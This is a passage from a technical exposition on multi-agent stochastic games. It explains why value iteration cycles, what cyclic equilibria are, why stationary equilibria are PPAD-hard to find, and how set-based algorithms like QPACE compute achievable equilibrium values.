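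The utilitarian rule cycles even if it starts exactly at the equilibrium values. Both players are then indifferent in their own states, so the rule breaks each tie in favour of the other player. Player 2 gets 6 if player 1 sends and 4 if player 1 keeps. Player 1 gets 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. The rule therefore selects send/keep, which is part of the cycle.

### Value iteration falls into a cycle of five

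Value iteration from zero begins with the same four policies, but then selects keep/keep twice in a row.

| Round | Policy | Player 1's values (states 1, 2) | Player 2's values (states 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep/keep | 1.00, 3.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | Send/keep | 2.25, 5.25 | 3.75, 1.75 |
| 3 | Send/send | 3.94, 1.69 | 4.31, 2.81 |
| 4 | Keep/send | 3.95, 2.95 | 3.23, 3.23 |
| 5 | Keep/keep | 3.96, 5.21 | 2.43, 3.43 |
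| 6 | Keep/keep | 3.97, 6.91 | 1.82, 3.57 |
| 7 | Send/keep | 5.18, 8.18 | 5.68, 3.68 |
| 8 | Send/send | 6.14, 3.89 | 5.76, 4.26 |
| 9 | Keep/send | 5.60, 4.60 | 4.32, 4.32 |

The cycle never ends. In both round 4 and round 9, player 1's value is exactly 1 higher in state 1 than in state 2, and player 2's values are equal in the two states. A player's choice depends only on the difference between their two values, because adding the same amount to both makes keeping and sending better by the same amount. The choices after round 9 therefore repeat those after round 4, which leads to the same differences in round 14, and so on.

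No ties occur, and the closest comparison is player 1's in round 6, where keeping is better by 0.0625. Every selection rule that returns an equilibrium must therefore make the same choices, which proves Zinkevich and colleagues' theorem that no rule converges to the stationary equilibrium of this game when the values start at zero. They also prove that the utilitarian rule fails in every NoSDE game, whatever the starting values.

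Averaging the policies over the cycle does not give the equilibrium. Each player sends in two of the five policies, a frequency of 0.4, which is close to player 2's equilibrium probability (0.417) but far from player 1's (0.667). Player 1's value in state 1 averages about 5.96 in the long run, compared with 4 in the equilibrium.

Shapley's contraction argument fails because player 2's choice in state 2 also determines what player 1 gets there. A tiny change in player 2's values can switch that choice and greatly change player 1's value, as in the jumps discussed earlier. In a zero-sum game, when one player is indifferent between two actions, so is the opponent, so a switch at a tie changes neither player's value.

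*Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2013) gives a counterexample for value iteration with Nash equilibria. Under every fixed rule for selecting an equilibrium, there are infinitely many rounds in which the current policy is not even an approximate equilibrium.

### Two games can have the same Q-values and different equilibria

A cleverer selection rule would have to recognise the equilibrium Q-values and return the right probabilities. In this game, those Q-values are as follows.

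| | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1:** player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| **State 1:** player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| **State 2:** player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| **State 2:** player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

In state 2, player 2 gets 4 from either action, so every mixed strategy is an equilibrium of the augmented stage game there. The probability of 5/12 comes from the requirement that player 1 be indifferent between keeping and sending in state 1, which cannot be inferred from state 2's Q-values.

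The Q-values of both states together are not enough either. Greenwald and colleagues change two of player 1's rewards, to $x$ for sending in state 1 and to $3+x$ when player 2 keeps in state 2. For any $x$ between −1 and 7/4, the game still has no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Player 1's indifference in state 1 now requires

$$x + \tfrac34 V_1(2) = 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_1(2) = \tfrac{16}{3} - \tfrac43 x .$$

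A higher $x$ raises the immediate reward for sending and lowers the continuation value by the same amount, so the Q-value of sending stays at 4. The same cancellation occurs in state 2, where player 1's Q-value when player 2 keeps is $3 + x + \tfrac34 V_1(2) = 7$. All eight Q-values are therefore unchanged. But player 2's probability of sending must now satisfy $7 - 4q = \tfrac{16}{3} - \tfrac43 x$, which gives

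$$q = \tfrac{5}{12} + \tfrac{x}{3} .$$

Player 2 sends with probability 5/12 when $x = 0$ and 3/4 when $x = 1$. A rule that uses only the Q-values must return the same policy in both games, so its policy is wrong in at least one. If it returns the first game's policy in the second game, player 1 can gain about 0.54 from state 1 by always sending. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has a counterpart with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium and different state values.

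Running the loop longer or learning the Q-values more accurately cannot solve this problem. For example, in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019) ran six learning rules on the original game, with a separate learner in each state. The average Q-values approached their equilibrium values under all six rules, but only two rules led player 1 to send with probability 2/3.

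The theorem applies only to methods that derive a policy from Q-values alone. An algorithm that also stored the state values could solve $7 - 4q = V_1(2) = \tfrac{16}{3}$ for the missing probability $q$. Zinkevich and colleagues mentioned this possibility but knew of no algorithm that used it. Such an algorithm would also need the correct equilibrium values, which the loop does not find.

Backward induction is a form of dynamic programming, and it finds an equilibrium of any finite-horizon game. The same calculation fails when used to get a stationary policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, therefore goes too far when he concludes from this theorem and the hardness of finding stationary equilibria that dynamic programming as a whole "has no general-sum sequential counterpart".

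### Cyclic equilibria

Value iteration solves the same linear programs as backward induction but returns only the last policy, so it discards the rest of a time-dependent equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore propose keeping one full cycle of policies.

A cyclic policy is a list of stationary policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ that the players follow in order, one per time step, before starting again at $\pi_1$. Each phase $j$ has its own values,

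$$Q_i^{\,j}(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i^{\,j+1}(s'), \qquad V_i^{\,j}(s)=\sum_a \pi_j(a\mid s)\,Q_i^{\,j}(s,a),$$

where phase $k+1$ is phase 1 again. The policy is a cyclic correlated equilibrium if $\pi_j$ satisfies the usual incentive constraints on $Q^{\,j}$ in every state and phase. By the one-shot deviation principle, no player can then gain from any deviation, however long. A stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium with $k = 1$.

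The reversal is necessary because value iteration chooses each round's policy to suit the values from the round before. The policy from round 9 is therefore optimal if the players next use the policy from round 8, then the one from round 7, and so on. Reading the table backwards from round 9 to round 5 gives the following cycle.

1. Keep/send
2. Send/send
3. Send/keep
4. Keep/keep
5. Keep/keep

Suppose the game is in state 2 when phase 3 begins. Player 2 keeps for three steps, then sends the game to state 1, and player 1 immediately sends it back. Over these five steps, player 1 earns 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and player 2 earns 1, 1, 1, 0, 3. Player 2 gives up a reward of 1 by sending because player 1 is about to send, which gives player 2 a reward of 3. Player 1 sends because player 2 will then keep for three steps.

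Both players do better in the cyclic equilibrium than in the stationary one. They average 1.8 and 1.2 per step, compared with about 1.21 and 1.13 if they randomise with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 forever. The improvement is specific to this example, since the definition of a cyclic equilibrium does not require it.

Zinkevich and colleagues' algorithm finds $k$ by searching earlier rounds for the values closest to those from the last round. In this example, if it stops after round 14 and searches at most seven rounds back, the closest match is round 9, so $k = 5$. The values in these two rounds still differ by as much as 0.39, but the five policies already form an exact equilibrium. With the utilitarian rule, the algorithm finds an exact cyclic equilibrium of every NoSDE game after finitely many rounds, from any starting values.

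In other games, the match may only ever be approximate. If the last values differ by at most $e$ from those $k$ rounds earlier, Zinkevich and colleagues state that the result is an approximate cyclic equilibrium with error

$$\frac{e\,\gamma}{1-\gamma^k} .$$

When $k = 1$, this is the earlier stopping bound. As with that bound, the safe bound is twice as large if some of a player's values rose and others fell. A longer cycle reduces the multiplier on $e$. For $\gamma = 3/4$, it falls from 3 when $k = 1$ to about 0.98 when $k = 5$.

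Reversing the cycle from policy iteration does not work here. Policy iteration evaluates each policy as if the players will follow it forever, so its policies need not be best replies to the policies that come next. If the players repeat keep/send, send/send, send/keep, keep/keep, player 1 gains 0.0625 by keeping in state 1 during the send/keep phase. The second keep/keep phase in the five-step cycle removes this incentive.

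### How often cycles appear in random games

Zinkevich and colleagues also looked for cycles in the tests on random games described earlier. Each joint action in each state led to a single next state, picked at random when the game was generated. After 1,000 rounds, they checked whether the values had entered a cycle of at most 100 rounds, using the same tolerance as for convergence. If the values had not converged by then, slow convergence cannot be the reason, because the discount factor was 0.75 and $0.75^{1000}$ is effectively zero.

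The first experiment used 36,000 turn-taking games, 1,000 for each combination of 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions. Value iteration reached a cycle, including cycles of length one, in 99.99% of them. In 48% of the games where it did not reach a stationary equilibrium, no deterministic stationary equilibrium existed. In the rest, one existed but value iteration did not find it. Value iteration can therefore cycle even in games that do not require randomisation.

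In the second experiment, both players chose at the same time, with two or three actions each and up to ten states. The utilitarian rule reached a cycle in about 99% of these games. Stationary equilibria were much harder to find, and all eight methods had failed in 26% of the larger games. That figure comes from 100 games, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. Zinkevich and colleagues attribute the higher failure rate in larger games to the greater chance that some subset of the states falls into a cycle.

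An approximate cycle always exists because the values stay within a bounded region, so two rounds must eventually have nearly the same values. But this argument allows very long cycles. Two players and ten states give 20 values between 0 and 396, and dividing that region into cells of width 0.0001 produces about $10^{132}$ cells, so the argument guarantees that two rounds share a cell only after about that many rounds. The experiments are informative because they found cycles of at most 100 rounds in almost every game.

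They do not cover random transitions or discount factors closer to 1, though. Greenwald and colleagues report that value iteration also ended in cycles in a model of automated price-setting. They left open whether value iteration always approaches a cyclic equilibrium, and whether every turn-taking game has a deterministic cyclic equilibrium.

### What players need in order to follow a cycle

Players must know the current phase as well as the current state. If a mediator sends recommendations at every step, it can also count the steps. Otherwise, the players need synchronised clocks. Suppose player 1's clock runs one step late in the two-state game. Player 1 then keeps for one step too many before sending, and the averages fall from 1.8 and 1.2 to 1.4 and 1.0. Player 2 would now do better in the stationary equilibrium.

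The players must also agree on where in the cycle to start. In the five-step cycle, state 1 is worth between about 2.6 and 6.3 to player 2, depending on the phase. If play starts in state 1, player 2 would most like to begin with send/keep, while player 1 would prefer send/send. The definition allows any starting phase, so choosing one is another selection problem.

Cycles can also get very long as players become more patient. Greenwald and colleagues give a second two-state game, in which the player whose turn it is can either send the game to the other state or quit and end it. Sending gives both players 0. If player A quits, A gets 1 and B gets −2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B gets −1. For discount factors above 1/2, there is again no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The cyclic equilibrium has 4 phases at $\gamma = 2/3$, 8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and more than 693,000 at $\gamma = 0.999999$.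 The cycle gets longer because player A keeps sending as long as 2 later is worth more than 1 now, and a reward takes about $\ln 2/(1-\gamma)$ steps to lose half its value.

Both players send in all but three phases of that long cycle, so it can be stored compactly, but in general a cycle needs a separate policy for each phase. A cyclic equilibrium is still simpler to play than many history-dependent ones, because players only have to count steps and need not remember or punish past behaviour. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium is also much easier to compute when policies can depend on time.

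## Can any fast algorithm find an equilibrium policy that does not change over time?

Correlated value iteration and correlated policy iteration can both cycle forever without reaching a stationary equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can find one quickly in every game.

### What PPAD-hardness means

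Many hardness results concern whether a solution exists, such as an assignment that satisfies a logical formula. Here, every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, and a computer can check a proposed one quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding one.

PPAD is the class of search problems that a fast computation can turn into the following one. A huge map has one-way roads between towns, with at most one road into each town and at most one road out, so every connected group of towns forms a line or a loop. We are given a town with a road out but no road in, and must find the other end of its line or either end of any other line. The line must end somewhere, so every problem in PPAD has a solution. A short program lists the roads at any given town, but the number of towns can be exponential in the program's length, so following the line may take far too long.

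Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to PPAD and that a fast algorithm for it would solve every other problem in PPAD quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, so a method can still work well on many of the games that people want to solve.

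### With turn-taking, correlation adds nothing

Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem covers games with two players, a discount factor of 1/2, and a single player in control of each state. For some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, whatever the starting state. Because $\varepsilon$ is the same for all games, the problem is hard even when the tolerance does not shrink as the games grow. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so finding a stationary correlated equilibrium is at least as hard.

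In a one-shot game, a linear program finds both kinds of equilibrium easily. But a mediator helps at the crossing only because both drivers act at once, whereas in a turn-taking game one player's action decides everything that happens in a state. Given any stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game, we can have the player who controls each state draw an action with the same probabilities as before, and have the other player always take some fixed action there. Rewards and transitions do not change, and neither do the players' values or their possible gains from deviating. The players now act independently, so the new policy is a Nash equilibrium. Farina and colleagues call this equilibrium collapse. A fast algorithm for stationary coarse correlated equilibria would therefore also find stationary Nash equilibria in turn-taking games.

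### Building a circuit out of a game

Those Nash equilibria are hard to find because the choices in different states can constrain one another like the gates of a circuit. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) gives a simpler proof of this hardness than the original, based on a PPAD-complete problem called Pure-Circuit. The task is to label every node of a circuit 0, 1 or "undecided" so that its gates work correctly.

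- **NOT:** if the input is 0 or 1, the output is the opposite.
- **OR:** the output is 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
- **PURIFY:** if the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it. If the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

The circuit may contain loops, so we cannot solve it by working from inputs to outputs. Without PURIFY gates, labelling every node "undecided" would be a solution.

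In Hansen and Nie's game, each node of the circuit is a state, and the player who controls it chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 1 gives the other player a reward of 1. Suppose a NOT gate has input $u$, controlled by player 2, and output $v$, controlled by player 1. In state $v$, choosing 0 leads to $u$, while choosing 1 leads to a side state that gives player 1 a fixed reward, say 2/3, after which neither player receives anything.

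At a discount factor of 1/2, choosing 1 is therefore worth 1/3. If player 2 chooses 1 in $u$ with probability $p_u$, choosing 0 is worth at least $p_u/2$, and at most $p_u/2 + 1/6$ once we include all later rewards. So in an exact equilibrium, player 1 must act like a NOT gate, choosing 1 if $p_u$ is below 1/3 and 0 if $p_u$ is above 2/3. Similar constructions implement the other two gates, so the equilibrium probabilities give a solution of the circuit.

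The gates also work in approximate equilibria if their numbers are chosen more carefully. Hansen and Nie prove hardness for every tolerance below $(3-2\sqrt2)/288$, about 0.0006, when values lie between 0 and 1.

They also prove that finding an exact stationary Nash equilibrium of a two-player turn-taking game belongs to PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete. In these games, a linear program can recover the players' probabilities from the equilibrium values, as in the previous section's two-state game, but finding those values is hard. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, so a computer cannot always write it exactly as fractions.

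*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) independently proved hardness for turn-taking games with many players. Each player in the construction controls a single state and receives nonzero rewards in at most four states. Jin and colleagues noted that the result extends to coarse correlated equilibria, but left the two-player case open. Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for that case too, which is more difficult because a player who controls states in many gates might need conflicting rewards in the same state.

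Some restrictions make the problem easy. Jin and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-taking games in which each player receives rewards only in one state, which that player controls, and those rewards all have the same sign.

### One player controls all the transitions

After the work on equilibrium collapse, it was still unknown whether stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard to find only when they amount to Nash equilibria. Farina and colleagues answered this in July 2026 by proving that finding one is also PPAD-hard in games where both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects the transitions. This holds even with two players and two actions each. At a discount factor of 1/16, their proof covers every tolerance below 1/65,536, again with values between 0 and 1.

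Their construction also simulates a Pure-Circuit. In each node's state, the second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 whenever the second player chooses 1. The controller's action affects where the game goes next but not the controller's immediate reward. Two facts then hold in every approximate equilibrium with a small enough tolerance.

- If one of the controller's actions leads to a continuation value at least 1/256 higher than the other, the controller takes it with probability at least 15/16.
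- If the controller takes an action with probability at least 15/16, the second player takes the same action with probability above 3/4. Otherwise, the second player would gain by always taking it.

For a NOT gate from $u$ to $v$, the controller's action 0 in $v$ leads to $u$, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 1/2 to the controller. If the second player chooses 1 in $u$ with probability at most 1/4, then $u$ is worth at most

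$$\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac{19}{64}$$

to the controller. The final state is better, so the controller almost always chooses 1 in $v$, and the second player mostly copies. If the second player chooses 1 in $u$ with probability at least 3/4, then $u$ is worth at least 45/64, and both players mostly choose 0 in $v$.

This argument does not require the players to act independently. Farina and colleagues give an example of an equilibrium in which, in one state, a mediator tells both players to choose 0 with probability 4/5 and otherwise tells both to choose 1, so the second player always matches the first. If the players drew their actions independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 17/25 of the time. The second player would then do better by always choosing 0, so the policy would no longer be an equilibrium.

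Collapse would make single-controller games easier. Farina and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that efficiently finds stationary Nash equilibria in single-controller games where collapse occurs.

The problem is easy when the controller does not affect anybody's rewards. Suppose a dispatcher chooses each day which of two crossings a pair of drivers will meet at, and earns 1 whenever both yield. The drivers cannot influence where they go next, so their incentives depend only on that day's payoffs. Solving one linear program per crossing gives their recommendations, and the dispatcher then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If under these recommendations both drivers yield half the time at one crossing and a third of the time at the other, the dispatcher always chooses the first. The calculation is not circular, because the drivers' programs do not depend on the dispatcher's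 plan.

### Why the duality proof does not carry over

In one-shot games, Hart and Schmeidler's duality proof avoids fixed-point theorems and leads to a fast algorithm. Farina and colleagues explain why one might expect the same in single-controller games. We could try to set up a zero-sum Markov game in which one side chooses the recommendations and transitions, and the other looks for a profitable deviation by the controller. Shapley's contraction argument might then solve this game.

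The obstacle is that the constraints at different states depend on one another. In a one-shot game, the weights in each incentive constraint come from a fixed payoff table. In a Markov game, they are Q-values, so the constraints contain products such as

$$\pi(a \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_i^{\pi}(s') .$$

The last factor depends on the unknown probabilities in every state the players may reach from $s'$. An ordinary zero-sum Markov game lets each side choose freely in every state, so it cannot enforce constraints that link states. According to Farina and colleagues, the relaxed problem therefore has extra solutions that are not equilibria of the original game.

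The hardness theorem suggests no reformulation will fix this. A suitable contraction argument would also place the problem in PLS, a class of problems that repeated local improvement can solve, though perhaps slowly. Every problem in PPAD would then belong to PLS, which would be a major surprise.

### Requiring no gain only on average

The theorems so far use a definition of equilibrium that limits a player's gain from deviating, whatever the starting state. A weaker definition limits only the average gain when the game starts in a random state. For turn-taking games with $S$ states, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness under this weaker definition for a tolerance of $c/S$, where $c$ is a constant. When the players act independently, the gain from the best deviation is never negative, so if it averages at most $\varepsilon/S$ over $S$ equally likely starting states, it is at most $\varepsilon$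 from each of them.

In a single-controller game, a deviation can also break a useful correlation and lose value in some states, so gains and losses may cancel in the average. Farina and colleagues address this by giving the controller a small bonus when the players' actions differ. If the second player often fails to copy the controller, then either the second player gains by taking a fixed action, or the correlation between the players' actions prevents that gain. In the second case, the controller can earn the bonus more often by drawing its action independently. This proves hardness for tolerances proportional to $1/S^2$.

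Under the average definition, a constant tolerance allows large gains in a small share of the states, so some gates may fail. Both papers therefore rely on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture for this case, which states that finding a solution remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail. The papers use different kinds of circuit, but *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two versions of the conjecture are equivalent. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of a stronger form, but still states its own constant-tolerance result as conditional on the conjecture. If the conjecture holds, stationary equilibria are hard to find at constant tolerance under either definition.

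### Policies that may depend on time

The problem becomes much easier if the policy can change from step to step, because we can then cut the game off after $H$ steps and use backward induction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the cut-off is worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ at the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, we need

$$\frac{0.9^H}{1-0.9} \le 0.1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.9^H \le 0.01 ,$$

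and $H = 44$ is the smallest number that works. (The 47 steps given earlier came from a slightly looser formula, with the same tolerance written as 0.01 on a scale where values are at most 1.) A game with 100 states then takes 4,400 linear programs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same tolerance requires 688 steps.

After step 44, the players can follow any fixed rule, such as choosing at random. From any starting state, no player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating, even with a plan that depends on the whole history. This is because the policy is an exact equilibrium of the 44-step game, so a deviation cannot gain anything during those steps. The total value of all later rewards is less than 0.1.

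This guarantee applies at the start of the game. After 22 steps, a player might gain up to about 0.98, measured from that point, by changing strategy, and after 44 steps the policy may be far from an equilibrium. Solving 1,044 steps instead would keep the possible gain below 0.1 throughout the first 1,000 steps. The method does not produce a stationary policy, and repeating the policy from any one step forever may not give an equilibrium. The equilibrium it finds may also be a poor one, because the cut-off can rule out cooperation that an infinite horizon would support.

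Turn-taking games show how much the restriction to stationary policies matters. Jin and colleagues note that backward induction easily finds even a Nash equilibrium in these games, because each step only requires one player to pick the best action. In the two-state game, where rewards go up to 3 and $\gamma = 3/4$, backward induction takes 17 steps to reach a tolerance of 0.1. The resulting policy is the first 17 rounds of value iteration in reverse order. Neither player ever randomises in it, whereas both must in the only stationary equilibrium.

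The table below covers both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in games with a fixed discount factor and a complete payoff table for every state.

| Type of policy | Finding an approximate equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | PPAD-hard, even with two players | The probabilities in each state depend on those in other states |
| Nonstationary Markov | Polynomial time | Backward induction on a shortened game |
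| History-dependent | Polynomial time | The nonstationary Markov solution also qualifies |

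## What is gained by computing sets of values instead of single values?

Backward induction quickly finds an equilibrium that may depend on time, but it can miss much better ones. In Gan and Majumdar's cooperation game, described earlier, cooperating forever is worth 3 to each player at $\gamma = 2/3$, but backward induction and value iteration from 0 find only mutual defection, which is worth 0. Suppose that a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1.

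Let $V$ be the value of continuing. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth $1 + \tfrac23 V$ and defecting is worth 2, so cooperation requires a guess of at least 1.5 for $V$. Guessing too high can produce what Gan and Majumdar call "bubbles", which are promises of future value that no equilibrium can deliver.

We can avoid guessing by computing each state's achievable set, which contains every vector of player values that some equilibrium policy can produce from that state. In this game, the set contains both (0, 0) and (3, 3).

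### Values as rewards and punishments

When a state has several achievable values, the players can let past behaviour decide which one they get. This helps in the two-state game where both value iteration and policy iteration cycled. Suppose player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps. This is worth 9 to player 1 and 6 to player 2 from state 1. It is not an equilibrium as a stationary policy, because player 2 gets 4.5 by sending once and only 4 by keeping.

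Now suppose that if player 2 ever sends, both players switch permanently to the stationary equilibrium, in which they randomise. State 1 is then worth $\tfrac{16}{3}$ to player 2, so sending is worth $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{16}{3} = 4$, no more than keeping. This threat is credible because the players would switch to an equilibrium. With the threat in place, players 1 and 2 get 9 and 6 from state 1, compared with 4 and $5\tfrac13$ in the stationary equilibrium.

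Murray and Gordon turned this idea into an algorithm in *Multi-Robot Negotiation* (2007). They note that a general theorem covers players so patient that they hardly care which state a deviation leads to. When players are less patient, the achievable values depend on the details of the game and have to be computed. Their algorithm assumes that players see one another's past actions and can randomise publicly, and it needs a known equilibrium for punishing each player.

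1. For every state, start with a set that is too large, such as all vectors between the players' fallback values and the largest conceivable values.
2. For every joint action, compute all the vectors the players could get from it, by adding the immediate rewards to the discounted continuation values in the current sets.
3. Discard any vector that gives some player less than their best deviation followed by punishment.
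4. Combine the remaining vectors from all joint actions, and include every weighted average of them, since the players can randomise. This is the state's new set. Repeat from step 2.

In the cooperation game, the punishment is mutual defection, worth 0, and no value can exceed $2/(1-\tfrac23) = 6$. The first set is therefore the square from (0, 0) to (6, 6). After one round, mutual cooperation can be worth up to $1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 6 = 5$ to each player, and after two rounds, up to 4.33. After $k$ rounds, the top corner is at $3 + 3(\tfrac23)^k$ for each player, so it comes within 0.01 of the true value after 15 rounds. Step 3 always keeps (3, 3), because a player who deviates gets only 2, and it discards every plan in which one player defects alone, because the other player would rather defect too. The sets shrink to the line segment from (0, 0) to (3, 3).

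Exact sets can gain more corners with each round. Murray and Gordon therefore approximate each set by the convex hull of its farthest points in a fixed number of directions. They tested this on a two-wheeled robot, with one player controlling each wheel. Each player wanted the robot to visit their own list of landmarks, and could punish the other by stopping their own wheel. The game had about 25,000 states and nine joint actions, with $\gamma = 0.99$. With two directions per state, the players tossed a coin to choose between two selfish routes. With four or more, they found a cooperative route that served both. Planning with 32 directions took a few hours on a desktop computer.

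The players must still agree on one point in the set. Murray and Gordon use a bargaining procedure in which the players take turns making proposals. It leads them close to the point that maximises the product of their gains over a fallback plan. Neither the planner nor the bargaining procedure works in every game, but it is easy to check whether they apply.

### Making the program linear

Murray and Gordon's players randomise in public, so everyone knows the whole joint action in advance. If a mediator instead speaks to each player privately, the achievable values are the correlated equilibrium values, and computing the set of them requires a linear program.

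At a state $s$, the mediator chooses a probability $p(a)$ for each joint action and a vector $c(a)$ of promised values, one for each player. The promise includes the immediate reward and the discounted continuation value. It must lie in the set

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') ,$$

where $V(s')$ is now the current set for state $s'$, and the sum contains every vector we can form by picking one point from each set.

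Suppose that player $i$ disobeys, so that the players take joint action $b$ instead. Player $i$ then gets the immediate reward and is punished from the next step on. Write $t_i(s,b)$ for the total value of this, and $b = (b_i, a_{-i})$ for the joint action after a switch from $a_i$ to $b_i$. The incentive constraints become

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a)\,\big[\,c_i(a) - t_i(s,b)\,\big] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The $t_i$ are known numbers, but $p(a)\,c_i(a)$ is a product of two unknowns, so the constraint is quadratic. MacDermed and colleagues replace the whole product by one new vector of unknowns, $z(a) = p(a)\,c(a)$. The constraint is then linear:

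$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \big[\,z_i(a) - p(a)\,t_i(s,b)\,\big] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The promise must lie in $Q(s,a)$. If inequalities $h_j \cdot c(a) \le q_j(a)$ describe that set, multiplying them by $p(a)$ gives $h_j \cdot z(a) \le p(a)\,q_j(a)$, which is also linear because the $q_j(a)$ are known. When $p(a) > 0$, we recover the promise from the solution as $c(a) = z(a)/p(a)$. When $p(a) = 0$, no promise is needed, and the inequalities force $z(a)$ to be 0 because $Q(s,a)$ is bounded. The change of variables therefore neither adds nor removes equilibria. With two players and two actions each, the program has four probabilities and eight entries of $z$.

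In the cooperation game, suppose we use this program to maximise player 1's value minus player 2's, with (3, 3) available as a continuation. With probability 1/2 the mediator recommends that both players cooperate, and with probability 1/2 it recommends that only player 2 does. On average, player 1 gets $(3+2)/2 = 2.5$ and player 2 gets $(3-1)/2 = 1$. Player 2 is told to cooperate in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart, and it would also get 1 by defecting.

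If the mediator tells player 1 to defect, player 1 gets 2 by obeying. Cooperating instead would continue the game, and would be worth 3 if normal cooperation followed. The mediator must therefore punish player 1 for cooperating when told to defect. It can do this by having both players defect at the next step, which makes disobeying worth only 1.

With private recommendations, the achievable set is a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (2.5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 2.5). Both players do worse at (2.5, 1) and (1, 2.5) than at (3, 3), but those two corners could serve as rewards or punishments in other states that lead to this one.

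### Storing the sets

The program needs a manageable description of every set. Two years after Murray and Gordon, Mac Dermed and Isbell, in *Solving Stochastic Games*, identified two obstacles to running the exact algorithm: the number of faces of a set may grow without limit, and the sets may keep shrinking forever. They solved the first by enclosing each set in an intersection of half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The directions of the boundaries are fixed, and only their positions, called offsets, change from round to round.

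MacDermed and colleagues illustrate this with the one-shot crossing game and eight directions. The offsets limit each driver's payoff to between 2 and 7, the average of the two payoffs to between 3.6 and 5.25, and the difference between them to at most 5. These bounds allow some points that no equilibrium achieves, such as 7 for the row driver and 3.5 for the column driver. In the equilibrium that gives the row driver 7, the column driver gets only 2. Using more directions would give a tighter fit. Overestimating the set is safe in one sense, because it never rules out a genuine equilibrium.

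Fixed directions also make it easy to average over random next states. The farthest point of a weighted sum of sets in a given direction is the weighted sum of the farthest points of the individual sets. The offsets of $Q(s,a)$ are therefore

$$q_j(a) = h_j \cdot r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v_j(s') ,$$

where $v_j(s')$ is the offset of $V(s')$ in direction $j$. For two players this introduces no further error when neighbouring directions all touch the sets, and with more players the error is small if there are enough directions.

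MacDermed and colleagues call the resulting algorithm QPACE. In every round, it solves one linear program for each state and direction, with the objective

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_a h_j \cdot z(a) .$$

The optimal value is the new offset $v_j(s)$. With ten states and eight directions, each round requires solving 80 linear programs. Each program is usually similar to the one for the same state and direction in the previous round, so the solver starts from that earlier program's solution.

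QPACE computes the punishment values before the main loop. To punish player $i$, the other players act as one opponent who wants only to minimise $i$'s value, which gives a zero-sum game at each state. These threats are as harsh as possible, but carrying them out might also hurt the punishers. MacDermed and colleagues describe an extension with credible threats. It treats the punishment values as unknowns too, restricts them to the achievable sets, and removes the new products in the same way.

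Mac Dermed and Isbell dealt with the second obstacle by stopping the algorithm when no set changes by more than some $\varepsilon$. They state that the players can then gain at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating, and that no exact equilibrium is better for everyone than the value the algorithm selects. In one of their tests, rewards lay between −1 and 1, $\gamma$ was 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.02, so the bound on the gain from deviating was 0.2, with values between −10 and 10.

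One of their examples is the game from the section on cycles, in which the player whose turn it is can quit or send the game to the other player. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the achievable set starting from A's state is a triangle.

| Corner (A, B) | How the players reach it |
|---|---|
| 1, −2 | A quits at once |
| 1.8, −0.9 | A sends, and B quits |
| 1, −0.5 | A always sends, and B quits with probability 0.19 at each turn |

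B quits when told to because of a threat: if B sends instead, A quits at the next step, which is worth −1.8 to B instead of −1. In the last row, B's probability $q$ of quitting must give A exactly 1, so it solves $1 = 0.9\,[2q + 0.9(1-q)]$. (Mac Dermed and Isbell give it as 0.55, but that would give A exactly 1 only if nobody ever quit after B first sent, and A would then do better to quit.)

### How much faster QPACE is

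Mac Dermed and Isbell's algorithm stored the corners of each set and solved linear programs with several objectives. These programs became impractical to solve beyond about 15 joint actions, which ruled out games with more than four players.

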